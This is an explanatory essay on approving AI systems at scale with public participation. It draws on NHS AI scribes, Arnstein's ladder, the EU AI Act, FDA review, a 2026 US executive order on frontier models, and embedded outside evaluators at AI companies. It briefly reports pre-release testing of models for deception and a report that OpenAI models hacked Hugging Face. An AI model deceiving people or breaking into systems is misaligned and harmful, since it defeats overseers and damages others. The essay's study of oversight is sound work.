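# Approving AI Systems at Scale with Broad Public Participation

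## What it means to approve an AI system, and what counts as participation

Approving an AI system means making any decision that lets someone release, buy or use it. Regulators, public agencies, city councils, hospitals and the companies that build the systems all make such decisions. Public participation means that people outside the deciding organisation take part in the decision, especially the people the system affects. Planners were already arguing about participation in the 1960s, over urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. AI adds a problem of volume, because there are many systems in many places and they keep changing.

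A hospital's adoption of an AI note-taker shows how such decisions work. These tools, also called AI scribes or ambient voice technology, record the conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribe it and draft a summary for the patient's record. National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England have been told to set them up "at pace", according to *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) by Healthwatch England, which collects patients' views of health services.

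### Four points at which someone says yes

The first approval comes from the developer of the underlying model, a company the hospital may never deal with. AI scribes commonly run on the same large language models as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the law firm Bristows in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. These are foundation models, large general-purpose systems that many different applications are built on, and their developers decide when to release them and to whom. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) objects in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) that a few companies, and very few people inside them, make such decisions. Patients have little influence over them. Suresh and co-authors use the term "participatory ceiling" for the limit on how far communities can shape a model meant for nearly every use.

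Certification comes next, and whether a scribe needs it depends on what its maker intends it for. The British medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set out the rules in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation, for a clinician to check, is not a medical device. A scribe that also offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses is one, even if the maker adds a disclaimer. Two products with identical functions can be classified differently, because advertising that a summariser "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is enough to make it a device. Devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from an outside body. This is one form of conformity assessment, a check by the provider or an outsider that a product meets set requirements. The Royal College of Physicians has criticised the arrangement, partly because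 regulators may treat similar tools differently according to their marketing, and partly because it leaves individual clinicians and hospital trusts with a burden that device regulation would spread.

The hospital makes the third decision when it buys a system. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers, but NHS England leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local organisation. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, draws up a hazard log and a safety case, and completes a data protection impact assessment. An impact assessment is a structured report, written before a system goes into use, on whom the system may harm and how the organisation will limit that harm. The hospital can also run a pilot of up to four months, but the rules still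 apply during the pilot.

The last approval happens on the ward, where a clinician decides whether to switch the scribe on for a particular patient and checks the text before relying on it. NHS England advises hospitals to explain the recording beforehand and give patients the chance to object. Healthwatch found that staff do not need a patient's opt-in consent. Sometimes a doctor approves a scribe simply by starting to use it, without the earlier approvals. Barts Charity reported on a study of family doctors by Christina Derksen of Queen Mary University of London, who said that scribes were spreading "largely through informal adoption rather than coordinated implementation".

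Participation can achieve different things at each of these points. A patient who first hears about the scribe at the bedside can refuse it for herself, but by then the hospital has chosen the supplier, signed the contract and decided how long to keep the recordings.

### What scale means

An approval process is scalable if its cost and delay per system stay low as the number of systems, uses and places grows. Growth in any of the three makes it more expensive to consult people.

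Scale most obviously means the number of systems. Thirty suppliers offer AI scribes to the NHS, and a hospital also considers software for reading scans, predicting falls or scheduling beds. People judging a system need an explanation of what it does and time to question it, and what they learn about a scribe does little to help them judge a scan reader.

The work of consulting patients also grows with the number of places and uses. England had 215 NHS trusts in July 2025, each of which had to assess new technology for itself, as HLTH reported in *NHS to Launch 'Innovator Passport' to Streamline Medical Technology Adoption* (2025). If every trust convened its own patients to discuss a scribe, there would be 215 panels for one type of product, not counting those at family doctors' surgeries. The government's planned "innovator passport" would let all trusts use a technology once one of them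 had approved it. That would remove the duplication, but also a chance for patients at other trusts to have a say. Patients' approval of a scribe in one clinic also tells a hospital little about whether they would accept it in another. In Healthwatch's poll of 4,039 adults, 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse.

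The third line concerns updates. The MHRA notes that makers can rapidly add complex functions to a flexible product, and it expects them to reconsider the product's regulatory status with every change. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, asks hospitals for contracts that let them manage risks "at AI model update milestones". *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that AI systems are never "finished", so each new version calls for a fresh decision about who governs it. For example, patients who accepted a transcriber have not thereby accepted a later version that orders blood tests.

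### Users, affected people and the general public

The word "public" covers several groups whose interests differ. The US standards agency NIST separates them in *Appendix A*, a list of the people and organisations with a role in AI. End users operate a system for some purpose. Affected individuals and communities are all those who experience direct or indirect effects of the system or of decisions based on it, whether or not they use it. The general public is broader still and includes people whose only connection to the AI is living where an organisation uses it.

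In the hospital, the doctor is the user. The patient is an affected person, and so is a relative whose illness or conduct comes up in the conversation. The general public includes taxpayers and people with no appointment this year. Software companies have a strong reason to listen to users, because users decide whether the product is worth having. But the patient has to live with any mistakes in the record, even though it is the doctor who saves time on typing.

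Healthwatch gathered evidence from both the public and patients. Its nationally representative poll found opinion on the rollout almost evenly split, with 38% in support and 37% opposed, though strong opponents (21%) outnumbered strong supporters (11%). Healthwatch also collected 44 stories from people who chose to come forward. These stories cannot show how common a problem is, but they describe problems that a poll of mostly unaffected adults would miss, such as a patient with a communication disability whose AI-written notes did not match what they had meant to say. Affected people are also hard to find because many do not know they are affected. Nearly 90% of poll respondents with a recent appointment were unaware of any scribe, and the poll could not distinguish those whose doctor had not used one from those whose doctor had not mentioned it.

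### Arnstein's ladder

Inviting the right people does not determine how much power they get. The standard scale for measuring that power comes from Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as citizen power and sorts what officials called participation into eight rungs. The lowest two are non-participation, the next three are tokenism, and the top three are degrees of citizen power. The right-hand column applies each rung to the note-taker.

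| Rung | What happens | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on a committee to engineer their support | Managers show a patient board the supplier's brochure and then advertise its backing |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to cure the participants instead of the problem | Staff run sessions to calm patients' fears of recording and leave the tool as it is |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | Posters announce the scribe |
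| 4. Consultation | Officials collect opinions and promise nothing | Patients fill in a survey |
| 5. Placation | A few chosen people advise, and officials judge the advice | Two patients join an AI committee that managers dominate |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate and share decisions under rules neither can change alone | The contract needs the agreement of managers and a patients' organisation |
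| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold a majority or a veto | Patients fill most seats on the board that approves the scribe |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens govern the programme | A patient-run body holds the budget and decides whether to have a scribe |

Arnstein took her examples from real programmes. In her example of therapy, a young doctor at a Pennsylvania hospital sent a seriously ill baby home, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care classes instead of investigating the hospital. Her example of partnership was Philadelphia, where residents won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to hold up plans until the two sides had settled their differences. In New Haven residents held eleven of twenty-one seats, which she counted as delegated power, although the city council kept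 a final veto.

Money mattered as much as seats. The Philadelphia residents' organisation received more than $20,000 a month and hired its own planners. Arnstein thought partnership worked best where citizens could hire and fire their own technical advisers. This matters directly for AI, because a patients' group without an adviser must take the hospital's or the supplier's word for how the scribe performs.

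She also warned against reading the ladder too literally. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single group.

### Four modes of participation in AI

Half a century later, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) adapted this tradition to AI with four modes of participation: consultation, inclusion, collaboration and ownership. These range from letting participants state a preference to letting them run the process. Most of the 80 projects in the paper's review only consulted people.

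Consultation means asking people for their views while the organiser alone makes the decision. UC Davis Health (2025), a Californian hospital system, surveyed patients about its AI scribe and found that they worried about security. It accepted only vendors that use domestic servers, and it lets patients opt out. The survey may well have improved the terms, but the hospital system alone decided whether to buy the scribe.

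Under inclusion, people deliberate about options that others have defined. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* page describes a standing group that does this at Stanford Health Care, also in California. Its members are paid patient volunteers trained in the basics of AI. For each tool, an ethics team explains to a focus group of four, in plain English, what the tool does, why its proposers want it and how well it performs. The patients discuss possible problems, the ethicists draft a report, and the whole panel can suggest revisions. Recommendations then go to the health system's leaders. In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) report that the patients gave useful advice "without compromising the timeliness of assessments". They are part of the programme, and they describe one well-resourced hospital.

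Collaboration would go further by letting patients help write the options. Patients and clinicians might together draft a version of the scribe that stays off in mental health clinics, or one that transcribes but never composes letters, and the hospital would choose among them. With ownership, patients would set the procedure and decide the result, and could conclude that the hospital should have no scribe. Delgado and colleagues offer the modes as a description and do not argue that every project should aim for ownership.

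They also ask what is "on the table", and the answer is often more informative than the name of the mode. A panel can discuss an AI scribe at length and still have no say over whether to adopt it. Participation is meaningful when it can change the outcome, including whether anyone uses the system at all.

### Reasons for participation and reasons for speed

Delgado and colleagues divide the motives for participation into instrumental ones (it produces better results) and normative ones (people ought to have a say in what affects them).

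The main instrumental reason for participation is that it brings in local knowledge. Arnstein tells of planners in Denver who saw that local stores overcharged poor residents and assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. Residents explained that the same stores gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Similarly, a patient who was a health professional told Healthwatch about spotting a misdiagnosis, missed by the clinic, in a summary written by an AI scribe. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, argue that projects fail when they lack this kind of knowledge, and that participation also makes decision-makers more accountable to those who take part.

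The normative reasons for participation concern legitimacy and power. IHRB holds that people whose lives AI materially affects are "rights-holders", with a claim to influence whether or not their input improves the product. Arnstein saw the purpose of participation as redistributing power, and argued that without redistribution it merely let officials say they had heard all sides. Birhane and colleagues warn of an older example from the British empire, where administrators ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial rule appear consensual.

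One reason to make approval scalable is that patients are waiting for care. A study across nine London NHS services, which Healthwatch cites, found that scribes shortened appointments and let services see more patients, so slow approval also disadvantages patients. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a British advisory body, presented its proposals in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) as a route to faster access with proportionate safeguards. Another reason is to save the staff time that trusts spend repeating each other's assessments.

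The third is consistency, and members of the public have themselves asked for central rules. In March 2026 an AI company, Newton's Tree, commissioned a dialogue with 41 people about AI scribes. According to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026), participants wanted national bodies to check security, staff training and accuracy, and patients to be able to opt out. They were asking for a common standard and individual choice, neither of which requires a patients' vote in every hospital.

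The reasons for meaningful participation still conflict with the reasons for scalable approval. Meaningful participation takes time, money and knowledge of a particular place, and each new system, site and update requires them again. Scalable approval needs less of all three because it decides once for many cases, usually at a distance from the people who live with the result. The OECD.AI post describes work with communities in Malawi on a crisis-reporting system, for which travel, translation and pay for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows.

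There are four views on how to approve AI systems at scale with broad public participation. In the first, experts review every system against common standards. In the second, affected communities decide, and may refuse a system outright. The third relies on mini-publics, small groups of residents drawn by lot to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. In the fourth, systems would be approved by default, but people would have a right of challenge, meaning they could make a formal objection that obliges someone to review the system or its approval. A rule of standing would determine who may object.

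## The case for expert and standardised review

Supporters of expert review want AI systems to be approved by people who have the training, equipment and access to test them, and who hold every applicant to the same requirements. The public takes part earlier, by electing the governments that write those requirements and appoint the reviewers.

Many of the risks are technical. Patients can tell a hospital whether they mind an AI scribe recording them, but to learn how often it leaves out a drug allergy, someone has to run it on hundreds of consultations and compare the summaries with the recordings. Testing whether a foundation model can break into computer networks takes security researchers, a lot of computing power and access to the model before its release.

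Some of the evidence also has to stay confidential. A published test of hacking ability would show attackers what to try, and developers could train a model to pass it. Developers are unlikely to give unreleased models to reviewers who cannot keep secrets.

Common standards make such review scalable. A committee may take years to agree on one, but thousands of companies can then apply it at little extra cost per system. A common standard also protects patients at hospitals with no patients' organisation and no staff who understand AI.

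Supporters add that elected governments already supply legitimacy. Voters elect legislatures, which create agencies to decide on individual medicines and aircraft on the public's behalf, and voters can replace a government whose agencies do the job badly.

### Himmelreich's argument against broader participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich turned this last point into a full argument. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, restate his central argument before replying to it. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

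1. Participation is expensive and slow, and it may lead to worse-informed decisions. Anyone who calls for more of it owes a justification.
2. A need for democratic legitimacy can supply one. Such a need arises from coercive power, from pervasive effects on people's lives, and from people's involvement in a shared system of cooperation.
3. AI creates no new coercion. It is coercive only in sectors that were coercive already, such as government and the courts.
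4. AI has no pervasive effects of its own. The social structures underneath it do.
5. AI neither creates nor extends anyone's involvement in a system of cooperation.
6. The call for more participation in AI therefore rests on weak grounds, and does not justify the costs.

A welfare office that buys software to detect fraud illustrates the middle steps. The office could already stop someone's benefits, so the coercion predates the software. If the software flags poor districts more often, the cause may be decades of uneven policing and record-keeping. Claimants and taxpayers were also already part of the same welfare system.

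Himmelreich also argues that broad participation would duplicate existing governance, use up resources in ways that cause new injustices, and take too narrow a moral view, and that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt the demand for it. He favours deliberation and wants to repair the shortcomings of existing democratic institutions, and he does not oppose democratic control of AI as such.

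The argument depends mainly on its first and third steps. The first is partly an empirical claim, and the burden varies. Stanford's well-resourced patient panel, for example, did not delay assessments. The third leaves questions open because, even if software adds no new coercion to a welfare office, claimants may already have had too little control over the office, and a new system may be their best chance to ask for more.

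### The reply: participation with "teeth"

Maas and Moreno Inglés, of Delft University of Technology, agree with much of this, and prefer representative groups to involving everyone in every decision. But they reject the claim that AI does not coerce. They argue that AI does not compel a particular act, as a tax demand does, but that hospitals, banks and courts have built it in so deeply that people can no longer opt out. They also deny that anyone can separate a system's effects from those of society. Designers put values into a system, for instance when they define "fair", and the system then reinforces those values.

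Coercion in the broad sense is not enough to justify public participation in approving AI systems. People cannot opt out of the electricity grid or the payment system either, and many countries leave both to regulators. Dependence is a good reason for public control, but that control could take the form of expert review.

Their second argument is stronger, and it applies to their own side as much as to Himmelreich. It uses the idea of domination from political philosophy, which means living at the mercy of another's will. The subjects of a benevolent dictator may live well, but they have no guarantee that he will treat them well tomorrow. Similarly, a developer that voluntarily invites patients to help with a design keeps all its power, because it can exclude them at any moment or pick the suggestions it likes.

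Maas and Moreno Inglés describe legal backing for participation, which they call "participation teeth". The law would require developers to include an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, in the design process. That person or body would suggest whom to involve and how many, and would check that developers took the input into account. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. They doubt that a statute could list the groups to invite, because even hospitals in the same country diagnose and treat patients differently.

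They also want economic backing, because the companies that own the computing power and data will keep setting the terms. As starting points, they suggest measures such as cooperatives owned by workers and users, and public ownership of digital assets at the lowest workable level, from local to global.

The legal proposal is closer to expert review than it first appears, because a trained specialist would apply a common rule to examine how a developer treated the people affected, much as another specialist examines the developer's data. That might well scale, but Maas and Moreno Inglés don't estimate the cost per system, so Himmelreich's first premise stands until someone tries the proposal. The philosophical dispute also continues. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions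 but accept that people still disagree about what democratising AI means.

### Frontier models under Executive Order 14409

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and the arguments from technical difficulty and confidentiality apply to them with most force. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, on 2 June 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

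1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, meaning a set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
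4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no timetable for release to the public. All of it is voluntary. One clause rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, and another rules out any new right that a person or company could enforce in court. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy forum, the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute anyway.

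The benchmark covers cyber capabilities only. A hospital learns nothing from it about whether a model writes accurate notes.

It soon became unclear whether participation was really voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Developers also face commercial pressure to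 take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for clients of the law firm Skadden, warns that developers who stay out may lose ground in competing for government contracts and early access.

The terms remain secret. The administration met its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Congressional Research Service had already noted in July that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks (*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

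In late September the White House added a second layer, again without legislation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that they promised internal controls, outside evaluation and an independent board-level committee to review progress. Nobody announced a means of enforcement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, nonetheless describes the commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

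Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body paid for by the industry. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reported from an interview with Politico. An industry budget could pay for such experts, but the money would come from the companies whose models the body assessed. Its independence would therefore depend on who appointed its staff and whether funders could withdraw their money.

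The claim that elected governments make this process legitimate is weak, because Congress passed no law setting it up and voters cannot judge rules they cannot read.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a much better claim, because an elected parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in public. Its requirements are binding, and most companies check their own compliance.

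A provider, usually the company that develops the AI system, first works out whether the system is "high-risk". High-risk systems are either AI in products that already need an outside check under EU law, such as many medical devices, or AI for listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and decisions on welfare benefits. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security.

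The next step is the conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own quality management and documentation against the Act and needs no outside approval. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such checks. The notified body that examines a medical device also assesses the AI inside it.

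The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider planned and documented from the start do not count as substantial.

The arrangement depends on technical standards, because a few of them can govern thousands of systems. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, are to specify how a company reaches and demonstrates it. The law presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard meets the requirement that the standard covers.

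Writing the standards has also been slow. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. With the standards unfinished, legislators moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A company selling recruitment software has sixteen more months to complete the assessment. Expert review costs little per system once the standards exist, but until then the people affected have no standard to rely on and no say in whether a system is approved.

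Self-assessment scales because the authorities do no work on most systems before release, but this means that even a company with a weak testing department judges its own tests. Supporters reply that regulators can demand the documents later and impose large fines. The Act also gives affected people a way to complain and encourages companies to involve stakeholders.

### AI medical devices in the United States

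In the United States, government reviewers examine every new medical device of moderate or high risk, and the system has still handled large numbers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised, which passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Most of these devices analyse medical images.

Well over nine in ten of these devices took a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker picks a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and must show that its own device is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The maker of a program that finds lung nodules on scans might compare it with an earlier nodule finder and report how each performs on a set of stored images. FDA staff aim to decide within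 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

A device without a predicate can instead go through a procedure called De Novo, after which it can serve as a predicate for others. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. The FDA can also authorise a plan for future updates together with the device, so that updates within the plan do not need a new application from the maker or a new decision from reviewers.

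The public rarely sees any of this before the decision. The FDA can refer an application to an advisory committee that meets in public, but it does so mainly for novel or high-risk devices, and a 510(k) usually involves no committee meeting. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and AI devices for mental health in November 2025, but neither meeting was about a particular company's application.

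One advantage of this division of labour is that a public meeting on mental health chatbots in general can inform dozens of later decisions, whereas a meeting on each chatbot would exhaust participants. But the committee only advises, and equivalence is a modest test, since a device can be as good as its predecessor without helping patients much.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

AI companies have recently given outside experts far closer access than regulators usually get. The practice grew out of pre-release testing. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations evaluate early versions of its models, and they tested GPT-5 in areas such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

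METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried a broader method in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to a wide range of private information. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved what it could disclose. It assessed companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release was imminent. Regular company-level reviews are one way for experts to keep up with frequent updates.

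Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

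These arrangements address the complaint that outsiders see only what a company shows them. But a bank examiner works for the state and has legal authority, whereas AI companies invited these assessors and agreed the terms with them. Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*. The companies still decide when to release a model, and the public's role is to read the reports.

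Companies do not always heed knowledgeable staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An embedded assessor who can publish has more leverage than an employee who emails a warning, but only if someone outside the company acts on the assessor's report.

### Value choices inside technical standards

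Critics object that a standard that looks technical often settles a question of values. Fraud detection is an example, because arithmetic forces a choice between values. Suppose software screens 1,000 benefit claimants in each of two districts. 200 claimants are committing fraud in the first district and 100 in the second. In both districts, the software flags 80% of the people committing fraud, and half of the people it flags are guilty, so it treats the districts alike on these measures.

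| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants committing fraud | 200 | 100 |
| Guilty claimants flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Innocent claimants flagged | 160 of 800 | 80 of 900 |
| Chance that an innocent claimant is flagged | 20% | about 9% |

An innocent person in the first district is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The agency could make that likelihood equal in both districts, but then the software would either find a smaller share of the fraud in one district or be wrong about a larger share of the people it flagged in the other. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain and the districts' fraud rates differ, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and a statistician has no special authority on that question.

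Defenders of expert review can accept the point and propose that a legislature decide how to trade one kind of error against another, while experts measure whether a system complies. This is a good reply where the legislature has decided. In the AI Act, it mostly used words such as "appropriate", which left the choice to standards committees. Committee members need time, expertise and usually an employer willing to pay for their attendance, and claimants seldom have any of these. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing the main trade-offs into law, or by putting a draft standard to the people it concerns before it takes effect.

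### Secrecy and the correction of mistakes

When review is secret, errors can go uncorrected for a long time. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch errors. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers cannot meaningfully challenge a decision they do not understand. Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that quietly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other.

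De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but proposes that they publish the rules even if they keep the tests secret. American export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length or computer performance that brought a product under control, and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, a time limit after which release is the default, and the criteria for choosing early-access partners. About 100 organisations had early access by August, but no criteria had been published. She would add written reasons, appeals to a different authority, and yearly statistics on the number of models reviewed and the results.

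The federation proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as a second set of experts. They would act as outside assessors, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on developers' money, which is an advantage over an industry-funded body. The extra step would take time, but the federation considers the delay manageable.

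Such reforms would remove much of the objection to secrecy. The public would learn more about decisions, but others would still make them. De Mooy's test is whether "a developer, an enterprise customer, or a member of Congress" could answer her five questions. That list does not include the people affected by a model's errors.

### Harm that appears only in use

Laboratory tests measure a system under conditions the tester chose. An AI scribe may perform well on clear recordings but badly with a patient who has a speech impairment, in a noisy clinic, or with a doctor too rushed to check the draft. A nodule finder that passed on stored images may fail with different scanners or patients. These failures come partly from the system and partly from the setting, so no central reviewer can find all of them in advance.

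More capable AI systems are harder to assess. De Mooy points out that risks increasingly arise when several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) share information, use tools and call on one another. A test of one model cannot show how errors spread through such a group, and the company that assembles the group may not have trained any of the models. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that assessors' methods are also falling behind.

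Supporters of expert review reply that approval does not have to end at release. The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents, and American medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries. Reviewers can also ask for a trial in a few hospitals before wider use, as NHS guidance allows for AI scribes. De Mooy would extend review from single models to whole systems of agents, including the tools and data they can access. Experts would still do all of this work, and existing regulators could take on much of it.

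However, it depends on someone noticing the harm and knowing what caused it. A patient who does not know about the scribe will probably blame the doctor for a mistake in her record, so reviewers will not receive the report they need.

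## The case for giving affected communities the decision

People who live with an AI system are often the first to notice when it goes wrong. Supporters of community power conclude that affected people should help decide whether an organisation uses a system, and should be able to refuse it. This view draws partly on participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions sought a say over new technology in their members' workplaces. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025) describes how participatory design later spread to groups such as patients and schoolchildren. The view also draws on the disability rights movement's principle of "nothing about us without us".

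### Local knowledge and the power to refuse

Affected people know things that developers and reviewers do not. Researchers who wanted machine translation for African languages, for example, lacked both the text to train it on and the people to judge the results. Ullstein and colleagues describe how more than 400 people without formal training, from at least 20 countries, helped produce datasets and tests for more than 30 languages. Birhane and colleagues regard the project as real empowerment because participants shaped the main decisions about the data. They also warn that companies could use the openly published results without giving anything back.

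AI can also harm people as groups, and individual consent does little to prevent that. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, point out that someone who sends DNA to a company also reveals information about relatives. They also cite police aerial surveillance of mostly Black neighbourhoods in Baltimore, which a federal appeals court assessed for its effect on whole communities. No resident could opt out of the surveillance. Privacy law gives rights to individuals and lets regulators represent society, but it has long offered little to the groups in between.

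On this view, communities share power only if they can refuse a system. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) summarises three kinds of participation that Sloane and co-authors distinguish. People take part through work when a company trains a model on their data without paying them or getting their consent, and through consultation when it invites them to a single focus group. The third kind, which Sloane and co-authors call participation as justice, is the only one in which communities help decide whether to build the system. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, whom Kaminski and Malgieri cite, wants communities to be able to veto the algorithms that public agencies use.

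The power to refuse can help people even if they never use it. For example, patients might ask a hospital to delete an AI scribe's recordings earlier. The hospital can treat this as a suggestion if patients can only comment on the scribe, but it has a reason to take the request to the supplier if they can block the contract.

A collective veto also binds people who want the system. If a panel banned an AI scribe, patients who hoped for shorter waits would lose it, even though those who dislike it can ask the doctor to switch it off. Individuals cannot opt out of a street camera or a benefit agency's fraud score, so the case for a collective veto is much stronger for those systems than for scribes.

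Organisations seldom let affected communities make this decision. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch complain in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that too many US state leaders plan how to introduce AI before deciding whether to use it. Clinicians, data scientists and ethicists dominate AI oversight in American hospitals and largely exclude patients, according to Mello and colleagues.

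### Consultation inside impact assessments

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations planning certain high-risk uses of personal data to write an impact assessment and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Kaminski and Malgieri note that a simple survey is enough under official guidelines. Regulators do not see every assessment, and organisations do not have to follow the views they collect.

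The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires less participation than its preamble suggests. The preamble consists of recitals, which explain the law's purpose but are not binding, while the articles set out the legal duties. Ullstein and colleagues compared the two and found twelve recitals on how providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) should engage with users and affected people. Five of these suggest consulting or involving people rather than only informing them, but the articles mostly leave this out.

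| Subject | What the recital suggests | What the article contains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider should involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | Article 9: the provider considers harm to under-18s and other vulnerable groups, with no duty to involve them |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployers could involve relevant stakeholders, such as representatives of affected groups | Article 27: the deployer assesses risks to affected groups, with no duty to involve them |
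| Design and data | Developers should include diverse people | Article 10: data must be sufficiently representative |
| Tests in real conditions | Members of the public take part | Article 60: informed consent and protection for the people tested |
| Codes of conduct | Stakeholders take part in design | Article 95: the same, but the codes are voluntary |

A welfare office could therefore complete its assessment without speaking to any claimants. It would have to tell claimants that it was using a high-risk system on them. Ullstein and colleagues accept that such information helps people check what an organisation does. But most of the technical documentation goes to the authorities, not the public.

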